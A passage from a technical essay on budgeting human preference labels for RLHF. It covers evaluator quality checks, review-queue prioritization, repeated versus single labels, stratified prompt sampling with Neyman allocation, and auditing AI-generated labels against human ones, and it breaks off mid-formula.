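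Liu and colleagues propose instead checking whether evaluators give the same answer when they see the same comparison again. If careful people repeat their answer 95% of the time, about ten repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random. But a person who always picks the longer response would pass every time. Because the method tests attention much better than judgment, a developer will probably want some ordinary check questions too.

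The developer can also use the results to set pay. In Liu and colleagues' analysis, a bonus that rises in proportion to the number of checks passed works better than a single pass-or-fail bonus when there are many checks. Quadrupling the number of checks reduces the developer's loss from not being able to observe effort directly to about a quarter of its original size under the proportional bonus, but only to a little under half under the pass-or-fail bonus.

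In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, each evaluator drew 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare people on the same material. Most batches also included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of an early model, which would reveal gradual changes in evaluators' standards. Their preference between the two stayed about the same. The researchers fired the weakest performers, but removing labels from people who agreed with the researchers less often did not improve the reward model. Labels that evaluators had marked as uncertain were also worth keeping, because a mediocre label usually still contains some information and the developer has already paid for it.

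When everyone draws from one queue, fast people take most of the work unless each person's share is limited. In Haas and colleagues' medical tasks, the fastest worker averaged 28.5 seconds per task and could finish eight times as many as the median worker. *CLAMShell* used these differences in speed to save time. Once all tasks in a batch had gone out, it gave free workers copies of unfinished ones and kept whichever answer came first. Together with replacing slow workers, this sped up labeling by as much as eight times. I would be wary of copying tasks this way for RLHF, because the first answer comes from whoever reads fastest, and the developer also pays for the unfinished copy.

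Heavy contributors also skew the data toward their personal tastes. Five of *WebGPT*'s 56 contractors supplied about half of its comparisons. If the five split their half evenly and the other 51 did the same with theirs, personal quirks would average out only as well as they would among 18 people sharing all the work evenly. Capping each person at 4% of the labels would raise that number to about 49, but the other 51 contractors would have to do 60% more work. If the five are also the most accurate, a strict cap could do more harm than good. A gentler rule would limit each person's share of each type of prompt, but not their total work, so that no one person sets the standard for a good poem or a good legal answer.

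Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show that shared raters can affect how many ratings researchers need to compare two models. They used social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same raters for a whole batch. 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference in accuracy between two simulated models when the analysis ignored the batches, but the number rose to 2,500 when it took them into account. The result concerns testing, not training, but it is a good reason to shuffle comparisons among evaluators before handing them out.

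### What to do when the queue is long

Content moderators face a similar problem on a much larger scale. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or one for every 4 million monthly posts. Platforms commonly use software with fixed thresholds, which removes posts it scores as clearly harmful, leaves up those it scores as clearly harmless, and sends the rest to reviewers. On a busy day, this can be far more posts than the reviewers can handle.

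*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that takes the queue into account. For each type of post, the software estimates the expected harm of deciding without human review, over the whole time that people will see the post. It sends a new post to a reviewer only if this harm, after weighting, is greater than the number of posts of that type already waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the next post comes from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how hard that type is to review.

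The rule thus requires a greater expected benefit from human review as the backlog grows. Lykouris and Weng prove that if posts stay visible for up to 100 times as long, losses grow about tenfold under their rule, compared with a hundredfold when software or people work alone. In simulations, the rule also did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. Lykouris and Weng didn't test it on a live platform.

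The pricing idea carries over to RLHF. Suppose a developer values a label on a coding comparison at 20 and one on small talk at 8, in the same units as the queue count. When six of each are waiting, both kinds go to evaluators, but when twelve of each are waiting, only the coding comparisons do. These values are hard to find. A moderator's decision mainly settles what happens to one post, whereas a preference label is useful only for what it teaches the model. Lykouris and Weng allow for learning with a separate fast lane for posts whose labels would improve the software, but they limit it to one post at a time, and in RLHF nearly every comparison would qualify for it. They also assume that reviewers always discover the truth about a post, which often doesn't hold for evaluators judging comparisons.

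Long queues can lower quality as well as cause delay. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the risk $\pi$ that it contains an error, and checks it only if

$$\pi > \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

$K$ is the cost of a missed error, $\kappa$ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors, and $\theta$ is the cost of a reviewer's time, which rises with congestion. In the numerical example, risky drafts become more common, the team gets busier, and the risk of error above which a draft gets checked rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% risk of error gets about half an hour of checking in the calmer case and none in the busier one. Each minute of checking delays everything else in the queue, so the best policy is to check less even though more drafts are risky.

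This is a theoretical result, and other models leave the effect out. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), for example, assumes that reviewers are always right and suggests studying a decline in accuracy under a growing backlog as future work. RLHF evaluators also may not see the queue. It affects them when a manager shortens the time allowed for each task, and since they can't pass a comparison through unchecked, they skim it and pick something. If a team speeds up from 12 to 15 judgments an hour and its accuracy slips from 85% to 80%, it delivers 25% more labels but 11% less information, and a developer who tracks only the label count would mistake this for an improvement.

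### One label or several

The developer must also decide how many people should judge each comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, individual evaluators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three evaluators agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

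The gain from voting was smaller than we might expect. If each evaluator is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is about 81% for $p = 0.72$. One explanation for the shortfall is that some comparisons are hard for everybody. If evaluators match the researchers 89% of the time on half the comparisons and 55% on the other half, the average is 72% and the majority reaches only 77%. The measured rates did vary with difficulty, from about 65% for the weakest evaluators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best on the easiest.

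The researchers' own mistakes could explain the shortfall equally well. On one set of summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If errors were independent, each researcher would be right about 84% of the time and each evaluator about 82%. A majority of three evaluators would then be right 92% of the time but match a researcher only 78% of the time. We can't tell from the published rates which explanation is correct. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, so discussion could clear up at least some of the disagreement.

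Labeling each comparison once yields more information than taking a majority vote, according to the information formula in the first section. At 72% accuracy, three labels on three different comparisons carry 0.43 bits in total. A majority of three labels on one comparison, if it is right 77% of the time, carries 0.22 bits, about half as much for the same evaluator time. The next table gives the results for other accuracies, assuming independent errors.

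| Accuracy of one label | One label on each of three comparisons | Three labels on one comparison, all votes kept | Three labels on one comparison, majority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.022 bits | 0.021 bits | 0.016 bits |
| 0.72 | 0.43 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 0.85 | 1.17 bits | 0.74 bits | 0.67 bits |

Labeling more comparisons once each is always better than labeling fewer comparisons repeatedly. The advantage is larger when evaluators are accurate, since a second label adds little to a reliable first one. A developer that collects repeat labels should keep the individual votes, because a three-to-zero vote is much stronger evidence than a two-to-one vote, and recording only the majority choice loses that difference.

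Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached a similar conclusion for models that learn to classify. For a fixed total number of labels, with $r$ labels on each example, their upper limit on the model's extra error is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}}{1-2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures the doubt about the right answer that remains after $r$ labels. More repeats reduce $\beta$, but they also leave fewer examples to learn from. At an accuracy of 0.825, one, two and three labels per example give almost the same limit, and above it a single label is best. In experiments on images, single labels won even when workers were much less accurate, including a test with real crowd labels.

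Their method also judged workers without any repeats. It trained a model on the raw labels, compared each worker's answers with the model's predictions, gave less weight to workers who often disagreed, and trained again. Two rounds of this were enough. A developer could do the same with a reward model, but an evaluator who often disagrees with it may just have unusual tastes, because a preference may not have a right answer the way the label for an image of a dog does. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that designers have to decide whether to preserve disagreement or average it away.

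Repeated labels make more sense when comparisons are expensive to create, a cost that the calculations so far ignore. If errors are independent and the developer keeps every vote, three labels per comparison beat one once creating a comparison costs more than about a third as much as judging it. With the 77% majority that the OpenAI researchers measured, the break-even point is about 2.7 times the cost of judging. Prompts from ordinary users fall far below both thresholds. A request that takes an expert several hours to write is likely to exceed both, so it is worth labeling several times.

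To improve label quality, Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels on every comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded comparisons on which even those three differed widely. The remaining labels agreed very closely, partly because the filtering removed disagreement. The 40,476 published comparisons took at least 121,000 labels, enough to label three times as many comparisons once each. Reward models trained on the published comparisons set records on two public tests, but Wang and colleagues did not report whether a larger, noisier set with one label per comparison would have done better.

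A developer needs to have more than one person judge some of the comparisons. Otherwise it can't measure how much evaluators agree or notice a vendor with odd habits. The shared 10–20% in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* is a reasonable model because it leaves most of the evaluators' time for new comparisons.

Tests of finished models can require many more people per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items. The best number depends on what the test measures. On a set of 350 conversations rated for safety, Pandita and colleagues needed only 1,000 ratings to compare the full spread of opinion, with 40 to 100 people rating each item. On the toxicity comments,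 one rating per item was best for measuring accuracy against the most common answer.

Good prior information also reduces the need for repeat ratings. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers checked explanations of what individual neurons in an image-recognition network respond to. For most budgets, two raters per image were best when the researchers started with no expectations, and one was best when they started from another model's predictions. A trained reward model could supply such predictions in RLHF, so a developer might pay for second ratings early in a project and stop once the reward model predicts evaluators' preferences well.

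## Stratified sampling of prompts

The easiest way to choose prompts for comparison is to draw them at random from what users type, so that the data has the same mix of requests as ordinary use. Most labels then go to a few common kinds of request. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked for generated text, such as a short story, and only 1.9% asked the model to extract information from a passage. More than 96% of their data was in English. A random draw of 1,000 such prompts would contain about 19 extraction requests and fewer than 40 prompts in all other languages combined.

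In stratified sampling, the developer divides prompts into groups, called strata, and decides in advance how to split a limited budget of labels among them. Prompts are still drawn at random within each stratum. Advocates hope that a twentieth label for extraction will improve the reward model more than a 457th label for generation.

InstructGPT handled some rare kinds of prompts badly and others better. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it did so because few of its training prompts contained false premises. Yet it could answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. Both kinds of prompts were very rare in its training data, so some of what a model learns from common prompts evidently carries over to rare ones, although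 the team didn't measure how much.

### Estimating an average from strata

The theory of stratified sampling comes from surveys, where the aim is to estimate an average over a whole population. A comparable figure for language models is the overall win rate, meaning how often people prefer one model's responses to another's. Suppose stratum $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of users' prompts, and evaluators prefer the new model in a fraction $\hat{p}_h$ of the comparisons they judge there. The stratified estimate of the overall win rate is

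$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h$$

and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}}$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of labels in the stratum, with one label per comparison, and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of a single label. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, $S_h$ is 0.5 when the two models are evenly matched and 0.4 when one of them wins 80% of the time.

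The developer can choose $n_h$ in several ways. Proportional allocation follows the shares of use, so that $n_h \propto W_h$. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of labels. Cost-aware Neyman allocation extends a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934:

$$n_h \propto \frac{W_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

where $c_h$ is the cost of one label. To see where this comes from, consider what one more dollar buys. It pays for $1/c_h$ of a label, which lowers the squared standard error by about $W_h^2 S_h^2 / (n_h^2 c_h)$. If that amount is larger in one stratum than in another, the developer can gain by moving a dollar between them. At the best allocation it must therefore be the same everywhere, and solving for $n_h$ gives the rule.

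In an invented example, the budget is $17,000. Everyday requests make up 60% of use and cost $4 per label, programming makes up 30% at $16, and specialist questions in medicine or law make up 10% at $100. The standard deviation is 0.5 in every stratum. The rule then allocates labels in the ratio 30 : 7.5 : 1, or 1,500, 375 and 50 labels. This splits the money almost evenly, at $6,000, $6,000 and $5,000.

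| Allocation | Everyday labels | Programming labels | Specialist labels | Standard error, overall | Standard error, specialist only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-aware | 1,500 | 375 | 50 | 1.3 points | 7.1 points |
| Proportional | 593 | 297 | 99 | 1.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Equal | 142 | 142 | 142 | 2.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Cost-aware, at least 100 per stratum | 875 | 219 | 100 | 1.5 points | 5.0 points |

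Specialist questions take up 58% of the budget under proportional allocation and 83% under equal allocation. Matching the overall precision of cost-aware allocation would require budgets of about $25,300 and $81,200, respectively.

However, the cost-aware version gives imprecise estimates for specialist questions. With 50 labels and a standard error of 7 points, a measured win rate of 50% is compatible with anything from 36% to 64%, so the developer can't tell whether the new model gives better medical answers than the old one. It therefore makes sense to set a minimum number of labels for each stratum. As the last row shows, a minimum of 100 lowers the specialist error to 5 points and raises the overall error only from 1.3 to 1.5. Lowering the specialist error to 3 points would take 278 specialist labels, which cost more than the whole budget.

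Nearly all the saving in this example comes from buying cheap labels. If every label cost the same, the cost-aware rule would reduce to proportional allocation, because the standard deviations are equal. Dividing the prompts into strata adds little precision by itself. If the new model won 70% of everyday comparisons, 50% of programming comparisons and 30% of specialist comparisons, proportional stratification would give a standard error only 4% smaller than that of a simple random sample of the same size.

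The formula therefore never gives a stratum extra labels for being rare. In the example, specialist questions get 2.6% of the labels, about a quarter of their share of use. Giving rare prompts more than their share requires another reason, such as wanting a reliable figure for each stratum or expecting the reward model to learn more.

### Building the strata

People can sort prompts by hand if there aren't too many. For *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had annotators sort 59,396 prompts for image generators into seven categories, such as characters, animals and food. The annotators also removed prompts that made no sense, which left 52,057.

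For larger collections, developers use a tagging model. For *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) trained a small classifier to recognize seven task types, including math, coding and factual questions, from about 250 examples of each. The classifier matched human tags on 85% of 80 test prompts. GPT-4o matched them on 88%, or two or three more prompts, with no training examples, but it would have cost more to run on hundreds of thousands of prompts.

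Even when a classifier is 85% accurate, many of the prompts it tags as a rare category can belong elsewhere. Suppose it spreads its mistakes evenly over the six wrong categories. If a category makes up 10% of prompts, about a fifth of the prompts with its tag belong elsewhere. If it makes up 1%, about three quarters do. The overall estimate remains valid because the developer can define each stratum by its tag and count the tags exactly. But the separate figure for the rare category would mostly describe prompts from other categories, and specialists paid $100 a label would spend much of their time on everyday requests. Having an ordinary evaluator confirm rare tags first would be cheaper.

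Prompts can also be grouped by clustering, which doesn't require predefined categories. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together, and an algorithm then groups neighbors. Mirza and colleagues used clusters inside their categories. To select 1,000 coding examples, for instance, they would divide the coding examples into 1,000 clusters and take the best-scoring example from each, skipping clusters whose best example was weak. Clustering is good at preventing near-repeats, but developers may not be able to name a cluster or route its prompts to a particular expert.

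Difficulty is harder to define than subject because it depends on the person or model answering. Mirza and colleagues had 18 language models attempt 20,000 items and recorded how far above or below its usual score each model performed. They removed items that every model failed, since these were likely to contain errors, and trained another model to predict the average result. Difficulty scores like these go out of date as models improve.

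Developers also need to stop a few sources from filling a stratum. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, which catches customers who send the same template many times with small changes. They accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user, or about 0.6% of the 33,000 in the reward model's training set. They also split the data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, testing the model on requests similar to those it had trained on would have inflated its scores.

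### How developers have chosen their prompts

InstructGPT did not stratify its prompts. Its customer prompts reflected actual use, apart from a cap on prompts per user and the removal of duplicates. Its team came closest to deliberate coverage with the prompts that contractors wrote, some of which were based on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. People supplied all the preference labels.

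Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, also used human labels, but they chose prompts for variety. They had 1.8 million prompts that people had given to an image generator and could label only 10,000. Their algorithm linked each prompt to its 150 nearest neighbors by meaning. It then picked prompts one at a time, using a score based on how many of each prompt's neighbors remained unpicked, and recalculated the scores after every pick. The computation grows with the square of the number of prompts, so the team split the collection into 100 parts and picked 100 prompts from each, which reduced the computation about 100-fold.

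The resulting set of prompts was varied but far from balanced. Of the 8,878 prompts that evaluators found usable, 3,360 were about people and 2,407 were about art. Seven of the twelve categories, including food, plants and vehicles, together had fewer than 700 prompts. Xu and colleagues regard the set as diverse yet representative, and it reflects what people ask image generators for. A developer who needed separate results for pictures of plants would have to collect more prompts about plants.

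Zhang and colleagues wanted a more balanced set of prompts for the same kind of model. The prompts they collected were also concentrated in a few categories, so they had GPT-4 write more for the rare ones, and annotators removed the incoherent results. The final set had 66,389 prompts, more than a fifth of them added this way. Three people then judged each pair of images. This method can fill any category cheaply, but GPT-4 may not write prompts the way users do.

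The Chinese company 01.AI combined human and AI labels for the model it describes in *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024). People scored responses for the last stage of training the reward model, using different criteria for different kinds of prompt. For code, they scored correctness, style and how well the response followed instructions. To create preference pairs for training the policy, the company then sorted prompts by complexity, domain and how clear the user's intention was, adjusted the balance, and used the reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses to each. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* doesn't give the proportions before or after the adjustment.

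ByteDance divided the work similarly for a model that answers questions about images and video. According to *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), people compared responses to prompts balanced across all general visual abilities. To save time, the company first had an existing reward model suggest a ranking. ByteDance says this made judgments more consistent, though evaluators may also just accept the suggested ranking.

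ByteDance found that its prompts for the reinforcement learning stage leaned heavily toward some abilities and levels of difficulty. The team used a tagging model to assign each prompt to an ability, then drew a balanced sample. It generated several responses to each prompt and dropped the prompt if the best response scored little higher than the average. This is a simple form of active selection, which a later section covers. All the scores at this stage came from the reward model. ByteDance considers prompt coverage critical to the success of reinforcement learning, but gives no figures to support this.

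In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a large language model instead of people for the labeling. They wanted to train a policy on 15 qualities at once, including accuracy, candor and creativity. The model read each candidate query and listed the qualities on which responses could differ. A math problem, for example, can't reveal much about ethics. The team then chose 20,000 queries so that each quality had about the same number of relevant ones, because random sampling would have let common requests crowd out rarer ones. The same model later scored the policy's responses. The strata overlap because one query can test several qualities, so adding a query can change several totals at once. The balance also depends on how accurately the model identifies what each query tests.

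### Whether balanced prompts train a better model

None of the teams that balanced or diversified their prompts compared the result with a random draw of the same size. Tong and colleagues, for instance, used the same 20,000 queries for their own method and for the reinforcement learning baselines, so their gains are no evidence of the sampling's effect. Two experiments outside preference learning did include a random sample.

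ByteDance ran one such comparison while preparing its image data. It trained a small version of its model three times, with the same amount of computing each time, to name species from photographs. The photographs came from a collection that covers 366,600 species, most of them rarely photographed. One run used a random sample, and the other two used samples that limited the number of pictures per species. The last column of the table shows the results recalculated on the assumption that 90% of users' questions concern common species.

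| Training sample | Common species | Rare species | Simple average | Average if 90% of use is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million pictures at random | 78.9% | 10.5% | 44.7% | 72.1% |
| 46 million, at most 1,000 per species | 79.2% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 75.7% |
| 15 million, at most 100 per species | 60.3% | 89.4% | 74.9% | 63.2% |

The limit of 1,000 quadrupled accuracy on rare species without lowering it on common ones, presumably because there were more pictures of common species than were needed. The limit of 100 lowered accuracy on common species by 19 points. It has the best simple average, but when results are weighted by use, it does worse than the random sample unless rare species make up at least 19% of questions.

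Balancing the sample probably matters less for learning preferences than for learning to identify species. A model that recognizes sparrows still needs examples of an obscure beetle to identify it, whereas a preference for clear and accurate answers can carry over from one subject to another, as InstructGPT's handling of code suggests.

Mirza and colleagues ran the other experiment on instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example responses instead of preference labels. They chose 100,000 examples from a pool of 707,000 and trained five models on them. Their full method, which combined scores for quality and difficulty with clusters and category quotas, beat random sampling on average over 13 benchmarks, and it also beat training on the whole pool. Selecting by scores alone did less well, so spreading the examples across clusters and categories helped. But the quotas correct a lopsidedness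 that comes from picking only the highest-scoring examples, and a random sample doesn't have that problem.

Their second test more closely resembles the situation of a developer with skewed traffic. They built a pool of 366,000 examples in which two of the seven categories dominated, and drew 25,000 from it. The full method restored the balance, but the resulting model did slightly worse than one trained on a random sample, though the difference was not statistically significant. Mirza and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because they tried only one kind of skew and one model. I still count it as evidence against expecting large gains from balance alone.

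Neyman's formula can't settle which prompts to label for training a reward model, because it only minimizes the error of an average. If the new model wins half the time on each of two kinds of prompt, the standard deviation is 0.5 for both, and the formula samples both at the same rate. But if evaluators all agree about which responses are better on the first kind and are guessing on the second, the reward model can learn a great deal from the first set of labels and nothing from the second.

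The best allocation for training depends on how quickly the reward model learns. Suppose its error in each stratum falls in inverse proportion to the labels it gets there, at the same rate in every stratum, and labels in one stratum teach it nothing about the others. The best allocation for its average error is then

$$n_h \propto \sqrt{\frac{W_h}{c_h}}$$

In the $17,000 example, this gives about 950 everyday labels, 340 programming labels and 78 specialist labels. Specialist questions get over 50% more labels than under the cost-aware rule, though their share of labels is still smaller than their share of use. If everyday labels also improved the model on medicine and law, there would be less reason to collect extra specialist labels. A developer could check this by training reward models on different mixes of existing labels and testing each on every stratum, which needs computing but few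 new labels.

### Keeping balanced data in line with use

A sample that over-represents some prompts gives misleading totals unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose again that the new model wins 70% of everyday comparisons, 50% of programming comparisons and 30% of specialist ones. Its win rate in actual use is 60%. A plain average over all labels would come to 65% with the cost-aware allocation, which contains too many everyday prompts, and to 50% with equal numbers. To correct this, the developer multiplies each label by

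$$\frac{W_h}{n_h/n}$$

where $n$ is the total number of labels. In the cost-aware sample, each specialist label counts 3.85 times and each everyday label 0.77 times.

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT for toxic language using prompts drawn evenly across levels of toxicity, to see how the model coped with the worst ones. They note that this inflated the overall toxicity figures compared with the usual way of sampling from the test set. Comparisons between models on the same prompts remain fair, but the overall figures are not estimates of toxicity rates in ordinary use.

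It is less clear whether to use weights in training. If the developer added specialist labels so that the reward model would learn about medicine, reducing the weight of those labels to match medicine's share of use partly undoes that. A reward model large enough to learn each stratum separately may not need weights. A smaller one that must compromise between strata will favor the one with the most weight. Either way, the developer should measure accuracy on each stratum, then average the results weighted by each stratum's share of use.

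The mix of prompts that users send also changes over time. If specialist questions in the example grew from 10% to 20% of prompts and everyday requests shrank to 50%, the overall win rate would fall from 60% to 56% without any change in either model. An estimate with the old weights would be 4 points too high, three times its standard error. The developer can correct the weights by using a tagging model to measure the new shares, which requires no human labels. Changes within a stratum are harder to handle. If programmers stop asking for short functions and start asking for changes to whole projects, the stratum's share may stay the same, but the old labels describe work that people no longer request. The developer then has to label a fresh sample, and may also have to split the stratum or raise its cost per label.

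### What the data should represent

These corrections aim to match current use, and there is a good practical argument for doing so. Ouyang and colleagues compared a model trained on about 13,000 human-written responses, mostly to the kinds of prompt their customers sent, with two models each trained on about a million examples from public research datasets. On customers' prompts, evaluators preferred the models trained on public datasets only 27% and 30% of the time. Classification and question answering are common in such datasets because they are easy to score, but they made up only about 18% of customers' prompts. The style of the example responses probably also contributed to the gap.

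OpenAI's customers in 2022 were an unusual population to represent. Most came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees' contacts. Many were businesses, whose interests can differ from those of the people using their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. Use also depends on what a model can already do. People who get poor answers in Indonesian will stop asking in Indonesian, and a sample proportional to use will then contain even fewer Indonesian prompts. A developer who wants to serve these people has to weight Indonesian prompts according to the use it hopes for.

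The weights can also reflect harm. A wrong dose of medicine matters more than a dull short story, so a developer might count each medical prompt as ten. In the $17,000 example, raising the specialist weight this way would change the shares from 60:30:10 to about 32:16:53. The cost-aware rule would then assign about 137 labels to specialist questions instead of 50. Because the resulting average no longer reflects how people use the model, the developer should report it separately from the ordinary win rate.

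The same choice arises when selecting evaluators. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. When the team trained reward models on labels from four fifths of the contractors, accuracy was 72.4% for those contractors and only slightly lower, 69.6%, for the rest. The reward models had therefore learned more than the tastes of individual contractors. But the same company had recruited and instructed everyone in the test, so the test can't show how well the models would predict other people's preferences.

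In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne argues that who should judge depends on what the judgments are for. In his extension model, evaluators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. The best evaluators are those who most reliably answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them. In the evidence model, evaluators help establish a fact about the world or about what a community believes. In the authority model, evaluators have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments.

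Prompts in different strata may need different evaluators. A question about a dose of medicine calls for evidence from someone qualified, and a majority vote among unqualified people would be a poor substitute. Judging whether a joke is offensive by community standards calls for a cross-section of the community. Checking whether a response follows the developer's style guide is a matter of extension. Deciding whether a model should argue for one side of a disputed political question is a better candidate for authority. Coyne recommends splitting evaluation into separate dimensions and choosing the role that fits each, instead of using one process for everything.

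The choice also affects quality control. Check questions with answers from the developer suit extension, and agreement among evaluators is useful when there is a fact to find. Neither works when evaluators represent a population with mixed opinions, because a developer that dismisses people for disagreeing with the majority will gradually remove the views it set out to measure. For community standards, Coyne favors giving the reward model the percentage split among evaluators instead of only the majority choice. He adds that the evidence and authority models may justify giving extra weight to particular groups. Ouyang and colleagues suggest the same for text that mainly affects a minority.

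Representing groups of people as well as types of prompt quickly uses up a budget. If the developer in the $17,000 example also wanted separate results for four groups of people, the 50 specialist labels would be split into 12 or 13 per group, with a standard error of about 14 points. The developer could merge groups, buy more labels or use cheaper evaluators. Cheaper evaluators are reasonable for questions about values, since anyone can represent their own opinion, but not for questions about medicine. It makes sense to run a small pilot first to find the prompts on which groups are likely to disagree, and to use representative panels only for those.

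## Using AI labels and saving people for the rest

A budget for human labels goes further if a model labels most comparisons and people judge only the rest. AI labels cost a fraction as much as human labels, arrive within seconds, and match a person's choice nearly as often as another person's would. An evaluator who judges an ordinary comparison may therefore add little that a model couldn't, and their time would be more useful on the comparisons that models get wrong.

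Bai and colleagues introduced the idea of using AI labels in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model labels preferences according to written principles (*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, 2026). They trained their reward model on a mixture of human and AI labels and didn't compare the two.

### The 2023 comparison of human and AI labels

Google researchers compared human and AI labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used public datasets in which people had chosen between two summaries of a Reddit post or two replies in a conversation. A large model, PaLM 2 L, labeled the same pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They then trained a policy much smaller than PaLM 2 L against each reward model and asked people to judge the results.

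To get a label, the researchers gave the model instructions, the text and both responses, and asked it to explain which response was better. They then measured how likely the model was to answer "1" or "2", so a label could be 60:40 instead of a plain choice. The order of the responses affected the answer. When the researchers swapped the two, PaLM 2 L picked the same position in 18% of pairs, and the smallest model in the family did so in 56%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

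| Test | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The first two differences are not statistically significant, and in direct comparisons people liked both policies equally. The researchers estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. At those prices, $1,000 buys about 16,700 AI labels or 1,500 human labels.

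Other results in the study are less favorable to AI labels. PaLM 2 L matched the human choice on 78% of summaries, slightly above the 73–77% at which people agreed with one another, but the researchers had kept only pairs on which the human evaluator was confident, and these are easier to match. On conversations, the best agreement rates were 69% and 72%. Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help either. The policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone. Combining the two kinds of label evidently isn't enough, and a developer has to decide which comparisons need a person.

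Agreement on summaries rose from 63% to 74% to 78% across three labeling models of increasing size. Today's models are far stronger than these three, so the 2023 figures probably understate how well AI labels now work.

### What people still add

AI labels have since become common. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes developers using models' judgments to train reward models and filter data. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) reports that a ChatGPT label on a short text costs under $0.003, about a twentieth of the cost of a crowd worker's label. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data. Outsiders don't know how the developers of the latest models balance AI and human labels.

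*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the best evidence for keeping people involved. The team tested several ways of cleaning public preference data of uneven quality. Filtering the data with models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points.

However, the people in that test had help. In a separate test, evaluators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which may be noise because the three groups of data differed by up to 0.6 points before the test began. The gain was 1.1 points when evaluators also had a model's notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. People without help did little better than models alone, and nearly all of the gain came from people working with models.

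The team then used a small number of verified labels to guide a much larger number of AI labels. In each of eight rounds, it tested the current reward model on pairs that people had verified. For every mistake, it retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. A group of models labeled these pairs, using similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. This improved the reward model's score by 0.9 points over plain AI labeling. The eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The resulting reward model and the labeling models then processed the rest of the data without human help, and the final set contained 26 million pairs. The labeling models date from 2025 or earlier, and better ones might need fewer examples.

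### Auditing a random sample

The simplest division of labor is to have a model label everything and people check a sample. The developer writes the instructions and runs the model on every comparison, with the two responses shown in both orders. The developer then picks some comparisons at random and gives them to evaluators, who should not see the AI label because they might accept it without judging for themselves. The agreement rate on this sample shows whether the AI labels are good enough to use. With 500 comparisons and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. If agreement is too low, the developer can rewrite the instructions or try another model, then check a fresh sample.

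The audit can also correct the AI labels' average. Suppose a developer wants the win rate of a new model over an old one. Each label $f$ from the AI is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $Y$ is the human label on the same scale. With AI labels on $N$ comparisons and both kinds of label on a random sample of $n$ others, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - f_j)$$

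Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose the AI's labels give a win rate of 56% overall, but on the audited comparisons they give 55% and people's labels give 50%. The correction is then −5 points, and the estimate is 51%. This removes a consistent bias toward the new model, even if the developer doesn't know the cause.

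How much human work this saves depends on the agreement rate $a$. On a balanced question, where each model wins half the time and the AI errs equally often in both directions, the squared standard error is

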